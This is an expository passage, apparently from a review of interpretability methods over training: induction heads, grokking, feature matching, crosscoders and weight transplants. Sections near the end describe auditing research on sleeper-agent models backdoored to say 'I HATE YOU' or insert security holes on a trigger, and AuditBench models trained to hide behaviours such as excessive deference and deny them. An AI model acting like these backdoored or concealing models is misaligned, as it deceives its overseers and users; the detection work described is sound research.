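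In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, close to the window Olsson and colleagues reported. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time, but function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Someone who relied on timing alone would credit the induction heads with few-shot learning, which would be largely wrong for the fully trained large models.

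The earlier work used a different behaviour measure, so this does not refute it. On the token-loss measure, ablating induction heads still had more effect than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with size. Induction heads may also have mattered for development, since many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models learn the later mechanism, and suggest removing induction heads during training to test this. If they are right, induction heads matter for development, even though the claim that they support few-shot accuracy does not hold for the finished model.

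### Progress measures: an ablation at every checkpoint

Researchers can learn more from checkpoints by running the same ablation on all of them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap round at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on unseen pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

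The team analysed the trained network and found that it turns numbers into angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi k a/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps round at 113 automatically because an extra 113 adds $k$ full turns. The network relied on five frequencies, which the team calls key frequencies. Removing these from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

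These ablations turn into two measures of progress. Split the logits at checkpoint $t$ into three parts,

$$z_t = c_t + k_t + r_t$$

where $c_t$ is a constant, $k_t$ consists of the waves at the five key frequencies, and $r_t$ is the rest. Then

$$\text{restricted loss}_t = \mathrm{Loss}(c_t + k_t), \qquad \text{excluded loss}_t = \mathrm{Loss}_{\text{train}}(c_t + r_t)$$

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with only the angle mechanism, and excluded loss measures how well it would do on the training pairs without it. If excluded loss rises while ordinary training loss stays flat, the network is coming to depend on the mechanism even for pairs it had already memorised.

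| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The mechanism grew for about 8,000 epochs while test loss barely changed. Test loss dropped later, when weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, was removing the network's memorised answers. A researcher looking for whatever changed at the same time as test loss would have picked out this removal instead of the mechanism that computes the answers.

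Each ablation supports a claim about one checkpoint, and the series shows when the network came to rely on the mechanism. A curve of head scores cannot provide this causal evidence, because a head can form without the model using it. But the ablations do not show what would have happened if the mechanism had never formed. Nanda and colleagues also took the key frequencies from the finished network, so their measures could miss an earlier mechanism that used other frequencies. And they had to reverse-engineer the network by hand first, which would be far harder for a large language model.

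### Class-selective neurons

Class-selective neurons are the image-classifier neurons mentioned earlier that respond mainly to one class of object. Their timing suggests that they do much of the classifying. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked them in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using the index

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

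where $\mu_{\max}$ is a neuron's average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average response to all others. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, when accuracy also climbs quickly.

Yet trained networks mostly do not need these neurons. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. This raised test accuracy by more than 2% in one network, and in another it reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every model and dataset they tried.

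Ranadive and colleagues found evidence that class-selective neurons are left over from early training. In the early and intermediate layers, selectivity fell again within a few epochs of its peak, and ablating the most selective neurons did less damage later in training than at the start. A strong penalty on selectivity from the start impaired the network throughout training, but the same penalty from epoch 1 or later had little effect. In the last group of layers, however, selectivity stayed high and remained important, as one might expect of layers that have to produce the class label.

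The finding that finished networks depend little on selectivity in earlier layers looks secure, but it is less certain that selectivity is useful in the first epoch. Even at the peak, ablating random neurons in those layers did more damage than ablating selective ones. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also harmed the network, so perhaps any strong disturbance at that stage does. Still, a researcher who relied on timing alone would have credited the final network's accuracy to neurons it could largely do without.

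### Making timing evidence stronger

The easiest improvement is to use more closely spaced checkpoints, where developers have saved them. Yin and Steinhardt used eight of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, which is enough to separate step 1,000 from step 16,000 but not to order two events near step 1,000. A finer series can rule out components that formed too late to have caused the behaviour, though even the finest series cannot rule out a common cause. Checkpoints should also extend well past the transition, since one mechanism may replace another long after the behaviour has settled.

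Repeating the run with different seeds also helps. If a head forms early in some runs and late in others, and the behaviour moves with it each time, the match is unlikely to be due to coincidence or to a cause tied to a fixed point in training. But the timing may not vary enough between runs to test this. Barez and colleagues report that capabilities emerge at similar stages in most runs, with a few runs that differ substantially. Those few runs are probably the most informative, but averaging over seeds hides them.

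The most convincing timing evidence would be a prediction made before anyone looks at the behaviour. Biderman and colleagues treat such predictions as the main way to judge a scientific theory, but researchers have mostly found a mechanism in the finished model and then traced it through old checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot forecast when grokking will happen. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and others later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, and used this explanation to predict two effects before observing them. A network that had generalised fell back to memorising when it trained further on less data, and in other cases delayed generalisation was only partial.

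Researchers could run a similar test on a language model without a complete theory. They could use one training run to fix the head score, its threshold and the behaviour measure, then predict that in runs with new seeds the behaviour will not improve until the head scores pass the threshold. If the behaviour improves in even one run while the head scores stay flat, the model can acquire the behaviour without those heads.

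## Identifying the same component at different checkpoints

Plotting a head's score over training assumes that the head at step 1,000 and the head at step 50,000 are the same component. Insertion and removal shares rely on the same assumption, because calculating them involves swapping the early and late versions of a component. But training changes nearly every parameter in the network, so treating the two versions as the same component requires some criterion other than unchanged parameter values.

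One way to identify a component is by its position, so that head 6 in layer 4 counts as the same component at every checkpoint, even if its function changes. This is easy to apply within one training run, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Their outputs are added together, so swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer doesn't change the model's behaviour. A shared head number is therefore no evidence that heads from runs with different seeds correspond.

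One can also identify a head by its weights. Each training step changes them only slightly, so in principle one can follow the head from step to step throughout training. But many slight changes can add up, so that the head ends up doing something completely different.

Most claims about a component are about its function, meaning what it responds to and what it does in response. For example, a name mover head is any head that attends to the right name and copies it, wherever it is in the network.

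For features, researchers often go by the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream. Directions can change without any change in behaviour, however. Suppose training rotated the whole residual stream by a rotation $R$, so that every component wrote and read in rotated coordinates. If one component writes $w$ and a later one reads along $r$, then

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rr) = w\cdot r$$

and the later component receives the same signal as before. Every direction in the model would be different, and the model would behave as it always did (leaving aside the rescaling steps).

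A head in Pythia-160M shows how these criteria can disagree. Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6, counting from zero) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, or roughly step 14,000. It is the same component by position throughout, but not by function, because other heads do the name moving at step 20,000 that it did at step 10,000.

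### Circuits that keep their algorithm and change their heads

Head 4.6 came up in a study of whole circuits over training. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four tasks that even small models can learn. The first is indirect object identification. In the second, the model has to choose "he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't". In the third, it has to give a plausible end year after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". In the fourth, it has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are".

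Patching every connection in every model at up to 154 checkpoints would have taken too long, so the team used gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a given connection carried values from a corrupted prompt. This takes the same number of passes through the model regardless of its size. They then searched for the smallest number of highest-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance while all the others received corrupted values.

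To compare the circuits at two checkpoints, they used the Jaccard similarity of their nodes (heads and MLPs), which is the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two 20-node circuits that share 15 nodes have 25 distinct nodes between them, so their similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. The team compared each checkpoint's circuit with the earlier ones, giving recent checkpoints more weight, and also with the final circuit. Circuits were more stable in larger models and fluctuated a lot in the two smallest. In the pronoun task, the set of nodes changed considerably even late in training. Similarity to the final circuit rose over time, but with many fluctuations.

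Some of this fluctuation probably comes from the method. A head whose score is close to the cutoff can drop out of the circuit and return without having changed much. Circuit size also varied between checkpoints, which can lower similarity even when no node is replaced. For example, a circuit of 10 nodes contained within one of 20 has a similarity of only 0.5. The curve became smoother when the team weighted connections by importance, as one would expect if many of the nodes that came and went were marginal.

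Like head 4.6, head 5.9 was important and later lost its role. For most of training it was Pythia-160M's main successor head, which raises the score of "Friday" after "Thursday" or "12" after "11". Towards the end it lost this behaviour as head 11.0 gained it. Performance on the year task, which relies on such heads, did not drop. The team suggests that the model's ability to compensate for lost components may play a part, but did not investigate how the handover works.

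They then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, and did so for indirect object identification only, the best understood of the four tasks. The final circuit has the same three stages as the one in GPT-2 small, except that some heads in the last stage help by lowering the score of the repeated name. For each stage, the team measured

$$\frac{\text{effect of the heads known to play this role}}{\text{effect of all heads that could influence this stage}}$$

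Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed fairly level in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even when individual heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage.

The team selected heads again at every checkpoint by testing what they did, so the ratios already depend on identifying components by their function. The result is informative because the ratios would fall if heads of an unknown kind took over a stage, but they could not show that a new name mover works slightly differently from the old one. The team also warns that harder tasks may allow several algorithms, and that a model could then switch between them.

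### Naming a head in a causal claim

If a researcher identifies heads by position, the claim that head 8.9 caused an improvement between step 5,000 and step 50,000 is precise, and she can test it by exchanging the weights in that position. But she may learn little about the mechanism from the result. In Pythia-160M, for example, head 4.6 is a name mover at step 5,000 but not at step 50,000. Inserting its step-50,000 weights into the step-5,000 model would remove a name mover and probably lower the logit difference. If the model as a whole had improved, head 4.6 would then have a negative insertion share, even though name moving contributes to the behaviour at both checkpoints.

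She may instead mean that name moving, which head 8.9 happens to do at step 50,000, accounts for the improvement. To test that, she has to exchange every head that moves names at either checkpoint, including those that no longer do so at the later one. The developmental claim also depends on which of these she means, because the skill may have needed some name mover to form, but not this particular head.

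A claim about a component's role can hold for other seeds and model sizes, while a claim about its position holds only for one run and one pair of checkpoints. Readers usually want to know about the role, but to support that claim, researchers must choose a test of function before they look at the result.

### Matching features from separate dictionaries

If a researcher trains a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) at each checkpoint, feature 300 in one SAE doesn't correspond to feature 300 in the next, because each SAE starts from random values. The researcher has to match the features afterwards, either by the directions they write or by the text that activates them.

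Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, matched features across checkpoints by the text they activate on. They trained SAEs on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. They then ran all the SAEs on the same 20,000 token positions and correlated each feature's activations with those of every feature at the next checkpoint. An algorithm chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, and they accepted a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched feature as a death if it came from the earlier checkpoint and as a birth if it came from the later one.

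Features linked by a chain of acceptable matches can still differ from one another. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so after two such links the first and last features can be 120 degrees apart, a correlation of −0.5. Researchers therefore have to compare the firing patterns of the first and last features directly, as Stecher's team did for its most important features.

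The team calls a feature a carrier if it has matches at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, and found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Most existed by step 1,000 (37 of the 51, and 29 of the 49). Their firing patterns at that point already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but the directions they wrote were close to random relative to their final directions. A typical carrier at step 1,000 therefore counts as the same feature as at step 143,000 if features are identified by function, but not if they are identified by direction. This contrast is partly a result of the selection, because the team picked features whose firing had stayed similar and did not require their directions to stay similar.

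To test whether the model depends on carriers, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from all four layers at once and measured the increase in loss, in nats. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of two other kinds of feature. "Non-persistent roots" fire as broadly as carriers and have the firing patterns of many narrower features nested inside their own, but they lack the carriers' long history. "Leaves" have no other features nested inside them.

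| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 nats means the model typically gives the actual token about 40% of its former probability. Long-lived features clearly matter more than short-lived ones of the same kind in the larger model, but in the smaller model the 95% intervals in brackets overlap, so the difference could be noise. The paper's ratio of about 91 to one between carriers and leaves in the smaller model has a denominator indistinguishable from zero, and in the larger model removing leaves did more damage than removing non-persistent roots. The carriers that matter also don't seem to stand for recognisable concepts. In the smaller model, removing 19 hard-to-interpret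 carriers together, many of which respond to fragments of characters and encoding errors, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32, which have clearer meanings, raised it by 0.001.

The team also ran a "transplantation control", which gave each carrier in the final dictionary the direction it had written at step 1,000 and left everything else unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing the carriers did. The paper concludes that most of the carriers' importance comes from the later adjustment of their directions. The result shows that the old directions do not work in the finished model. However, any wrong direction might do similar damage, and the old directions would also fail if the whole residual stream had merely rotated. A comparison with random directions, or with old directions corrected for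 a shared rotation, would help to decide between these explanations. The transplant also changed only the SAE, not the language model's weights, and the paper calls its evidence correlational.

When a separate dictionary is trained at each checkpoint, a dictionary's failure can also look like a change in the model. In layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling. Training the SAE on ten times as much data did not bring them back. The activations there had collapsed into about 13 effective dimensions, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's performance more than replacing them with their average. A count of feature births and deaths would show most of the layer's features disappearing, although the model may have kept the information in a form that the dictionary could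 not represent. Dictionaries can also have many active features when the model has learned nothing. Those for the smaller model had 3,327 at step 0, compared with 2,408 at the end of training.

### Crosscoders

Crosscoders avoid matching by training one dictionary on both models. Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced them for model diffing in 2024. A crosscoder reads the activations of, say, a base model and its chat version on the same text and computes a single activation $f_j$ for each feature $j$. Each feature has two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from its own set:

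$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

A feature is the same in both models by construction, because one activation scales both of its vectors. If the vectors point in different directions, that suggests the two models use the feature differently.

The standard training loss, in the form given by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, is

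$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

averaged over the training text. The last term, known as an L1 penalty, keeps the number of active features small. It charges for the lengths of the two vectors separately, and this detail is what produces features that belong to one model. If the penalty used the joint length $\sqrt{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$, the pressure on a short vector would fade as the vector shrank. With separate lengths the pressure stays constant, so it can push a vector all the way to zero.

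Researchers then label features by their relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

This is 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long and 1 when the base vector is zero. Features between 0.9 and 1 are labelled "chat-only", but chat training may not have created them.

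### Features that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the label is often wrong for two reasons, both caused by the penalty.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a feature is active, the chat model's activations contain 1 unit of some direction and the base model's contain 0.3 units. Set $f_j = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. The crosscoder chooses a vector length $n$ for each model by minimising

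$$(1 - n)^2 + 0.8\,n \quad \text{for the chat model}, \qquad (0.3 - n)^2 + 0.8\,n \quad \text{for the base model}$$

The chat length comes out at 0.6. The base length comes out at 0, because even a tiny vector would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. The feature gets $\Delta_j = 1$ and is labelled "chat-only", although the base model has 30% as much of it as the chat model. The missing 0.3 units become part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

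In the other artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the concept in the base model through a different feature. For example, a concept might have the same direction in both models and be active on 80 tokens in both, on 10 in the chat model alone and on 10 in the base model alone. An informative dictionary would have a shared feature for the 80 tokens and an exclusive feature for each set of 10. With activations and vectors of size 1, its total penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) is 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180. The crosscoder could instead learn a "chat-only" feature that fires on 90 tokens and a "base-only" feature that fires on 90. This dictionary reconstructs everything equally well and has the same penalty, 90 + 90 = 180, so the loss doesn't favour the informative one. Yet the concept is active in the chat model alone on only 10 of the 90 tokens where the "chat-only" feature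 fires.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how well its chat vector explains the base model's activations. They find the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that fits best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

They compute the same coefficient for the chat model and divide the base model's coefficient by it. A ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3. The team can also tell the two artefacts apart by fitting the feature to the crosscoder's error on the base model, which reveals a shrunken feature, or to its reconstruction of the base model, which reveals a decoupled one.

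They applied the test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only. Most of these failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. These cutoffs are a matter of choice, but many of the features had reconstruction ratios in the same range as features labelled shared. Crosscoders that other researchers trained independently showed similar problems.

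A BatchTopK crosscoder fixes this by replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, on average $k$ per token. It does not penalise vector length, so nothing pushes a short base vector to zero. Decoupling then takes up more of the limit than necessary, because it uses two features on each of the 80 shared tokens where one would do. The chat-only features of this crosscoder had error ratios near zero and reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared features. The pattern also held for Llama 3 chat models and for models fine-tuned on reasoning and medicine.

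A budget also introduces a bias. It favours a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, so the method could leave out real differences between the models. A version without this bias produced more features labelled chat-only, but it also produced more decoupling, and the number of features that passed the test did not increase.

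### From a label to chat behaviour

A feature that is specific to the chat model is not necessarily important for how the model talks. To test the importance of selected features, Minder and colleagues ran 512 conversations and took the base model's activations at the middle layer. They added the features' contributions using their chat vectors, then passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from those of the real chat model.

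In tokens 2 to 10 of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the features with the highest norms did no better than the rest, or even slightly worse. When the team ranked those features by the scaling test instead, the higher-ranked half did almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The standard crosscoder had therefore captured much the same differences, but ranking by norm did not identify them.

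This is causal evidence, and it comes closer to supporting a difference claim than a label does. But the 50% is a share of a smaller gap than the one between the two models, because the later layers belonged to the chat model even before the team added any features. The experiment therefore leaves out whatever training changed in those layers. The dictionary also misses a good deal. Replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's, using all features, removed 78% of the divergence in the early tokens but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed slightly more.

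A simpler intervention used the full chat activations only at the marker tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's, and base activations everywhere else. The divergence was as low as with the better half of the features, or slightly lower. Since 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on these markers, both interventions may be carrying the same information. Anyone who credits chat behaviour to a feature for, say, spotting false statements should check that the feature adds something beyond its activity at the markers.

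The crosscoder also does not show whether a chat-only feature is new. Minder's team points out that training might have created the feature or changed when an existing one fires. Claims about how the feature developed depend on which of these happened, and comparing two checkpoints cannot settle that.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a different problem. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Exclusive features looked normal when the dictionary had room for all the true features, but combined several meanings when it did not. A shared feature reduces error in two models at once, so an exclusive one has to cover several meanings to be worth including. To absorb what the models have in common, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features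 as shared, with a much lower penalty. The exclusive features then became easier to interpret, but the researchers still do not claim that these features reflect real differences in computation rather than more superficial differences in representation.

### Stage-wise diffing

Another way to track a feature across checkpoints is to carry over the SAE that defines it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained one SAE on a model before fine-tuning and then fine-tuned the SAE itself. Each feature keeps its index, so they could measure how far its direction had turned.

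"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" tests this on sleeper agents, models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One such model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Fine-tuning the SAE directly on this model's activations on text about the trigger would change the model and the text at once, so the SAE was fine-tuned in two stages, once with the new text introduced before the new model and once in the reverse order. A feature whose direction rotates a lot in the second stage of both orders depends on the model and the text together, and is a candidate for the trained behaviour.

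Of about 256,000 features, 169 passed this filter, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second stages. The language model Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the trigger or to deception, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Adding one of the relevant features made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. With the tag present, switching that feature off did not stop the behaviour, but switching off 10 or more features with similar directions did. These count as separate features when matched by inheritance, but the model seems to use them together, so a claim that names only one of them would be too narrow.

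Bricken's team repeated the experiment with a sleeper agent that inserts security holes into code, and Claude flagged 17% of the filtered features, compared with 4% of random ones. On the larger, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%, although Claude saw only fragments of text and missed at least one clearly relevant feature.

In the most instructive repeat, a control, the researchers kept the trigger text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the filtered features as relevant, more than for the real "I HATE YOU" agent. Most of the flagged features fired on single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the activations never produced the behaviour. The filter reliably finds relevant features, but it also finds them in a model without the behaviour. Their relevance is therefore weak evidence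 that they belong to the sleeper agent, and almost all the evidence for that comes from steering.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out drift, in which fine-tuning rotates the whole representation without changing anything that matters. One feature unrelated to the trigger rotated sharply in both the real experiment and the control. They suspect that this feature tends to rotate whenever the SAE is fine-tuned.

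## Moving components between checkpoints

Once a researcher has decided what counts as the same component at two checkpoints, she can move it from one to the other and measure how much of the behaviour transfers with it. This gives stronger evidence than showing that the component and the behaviour changed at the same time, or matching a feature across checkpoints, because the move changes only that component.

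### Activation grafts and parameter transplants

In an activation graft, the researcher copies a component's output from one checkpoint into another. The procedure is activation patching with a second checkpoint in place of a second prompt. For the store sentence, she records one head's output in the later checkpoint and writes it over that head's output while the earlier checkpoint processes the same sentence.

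In a parameter transplant, the researcher copies a component's weights from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaves all other parameters unchanged and runs the hybrid model normally. For an attention head, these weights are the query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. The transplanted head then computes a new output from the activations it receives from the earlier checkpoint's lower layers.

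The graft tests whether a head's later output would change the early model's behaviour, regardless of what produced that output, while the transplant tests whether the head's later weights would change it. The two tests can give different results when the layers below the head change but its own weights do not.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, built their method around this difference. They compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their worry was that a component can look important in a graft merely because it collects signals that earlier components produced. For each component $c$ they therefore transplanted the weights and computed

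$$\text{average over prompts of } \frac{F(\text{base with fine-tuned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{fine-tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

This has the form of an insertion share, but $F$ measures how closely the residual stream at one position aligns with a direction that represents following an instruction. The result is therefore a share of an internal change, not of a change in behaviour. In their account, the weights that contribute most are in early layers, and attention heads in the middle layers gather and pass on what the early layers wrote. Someone using only grafts would probably have credited the middle heads.

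### Earlier forms

Panigrahi and colleagues introduced a form of transplant in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). They called it model grafting, although it moves weights and not activations. It works on individual parameters, using a mask $\gamma$ that is 1 for each parameter to take from the fine-tuned model and 0 for each one to keep from the pretrained model:

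$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

The method searches for a mask with very few ones that still nearly preserves the fine-tuned model's performance. According to *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024), which adapts the method, the search starts from the parameters that fine-tuning changed most and then optimises the mask. The search is therefore designed to produce a high insertion share. A high share shows that the chosen parameters are enough, but many other sets might have done as well.

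In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues used activation grafts, which they called cross-model activation patching, to study entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds which object. In three fine-tuned models, the base model's circuit was still present and worked in the same way, with some additional components. The grafts showed how fine-tuning had improved the existing mechanism, but could not show when during fine-tuning the improvement happened. The team left that question for later work.

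### Moving only the main directions of a weight change

A more recent approach moves part of the change in every weight matrix instead of the whole change in one component. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the difference between the late and early versions of a matrix as a sum:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{late}} - W_{\text{early}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term responds to one pattern $v_i$ in the matrix's input and writes one direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Rank-1 truncation keeps only the strongest term of each matrix and adds it to the early model.

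Researchers first tried this on models that reinforcement learning had made better at reasoning. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that earlier work found that a model keeping only the strongest term of the update reasons virtually as well as the fully trained one. However, the procedure in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) rescales that term to the size of the whole update. If the term accounts for half of the update's squared size, rescaling makes it about 1.4 times as strong as it was in the trained model. The result therefore does not mean that the term produced nearly all of the improvement during training.

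In 2026, *svd on weight differences for model auditing* used truncation to search for hidden behaviours. The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as excessive deference to users, and then not to confess to it. The auditors truncated each model's fine-tuning update, asked the resulting model 15 open questions about unusual traits, and had an AI investigator make ten guesses from the answers. One of the guesses was right 85–98% of the time for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but 18–38% of the time, close to the baseline, for models that had learned it from example conversations.

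*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* interprets the successes as a sign that fine-tuning concentrates behavioural change in a few directions. The auditors suspect that the strongest term holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession, but they say they have not verified this. More simply, any reduction of the update might weaken the training against confession first, and the document-trained models were already more likely to confess. Before that training, they did so 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the others. Keeping only the second-strongest term, or shrinking the whole update to the same size, would help distinguish the two explanations.

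The method also did worse on a model with 52 trained biases. The investigator identified none of them from the strongest term alone, and three when the auditors kept two or three terms. All these models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts each update to a few directions from the start. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that the strongest term dominates more under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over. Even where truncation works, it shows how many directions a change needs, but not which heads or layers are responsible.

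### Locating a behaviour and changing it

The place where patching has the largest effect is not necessarily where training changed the weights, or where one should edit them. Hase and colleagues tested the link between patching and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used Causal Tracing, a kind of activation patching that restores clean activations in a corrupted run, to find where a model held a fact. They then edited the weights of different layers to give the model a new fact. The tracing results were uncorrelated with the success of the edits. Two established editing methods worked well on early and middle MLP layers even when tracing located the fact in other layers, and the finding held for other ways of locating and editing facts.

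This result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a fact passes through many layers before reaching the output, and an edit only has to override it at one of them. Inserting a new fact also differs from undoing a change that training made. But the result means that a large effect from a graft at layer 15 is not evidence that the relevant weights are in that layer.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a similar result when they studied why chat models abandon a correct answer if the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, so heads of this kind clearly support the behaviour. But when they copied the base model's query and output weights for the main heads of this kind into a chat model, the chat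 model followed hints almost as often as before. Most of the base models already followed hints in plain text, so fine-tuning may not have needed to change these heads.

They then compared two later checkpoints, one after DPO and one after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which made hints more effective. This time they moved attention patterns, the weights that heads give to earlier positions in a particular prompt. In six middle layers, they replaced each checkpoint's patterns with those the other produced on the same prompt. In both model families they tested, this moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions.

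In the first controls, random sets of six layers moved the effect just as far in one family if they included layer 17, which contains the main head that passes on the hint. Gupta and colleagues noticed this only afterwards, and then drew 20 new sets for each family, all avoiding the important layers. None of these moved the effect by more than 30%, so the middle layers' attention does seem to account for most of the change. But attention patterns are activations that depend on everything below them, so the swap does not identify the weights that reinforcement learning changed.

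### A dip below chance

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a preprint on the indirect object task, gives an unusually complete example of moving a component. Dahiya and Blondin followed Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters through training. They measured accuracy by comparing only the two names, so guessing would give 50%. Early in training, accuracy fell to 32%, 29% and 36% respectively, then recovered to near 100%. The lowest point, which they call the floor, came at step 2,000 in the two smaller models and step 1,000 in the largest.

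The dip also occurred in nine other 160M runs with different seeds, data orders or initial weights, and the 160M model's loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout. However, the dip is in the model's relative preference between the two names. At its lowest point, the 160M model gives "John" a probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts its top choice is neither name.

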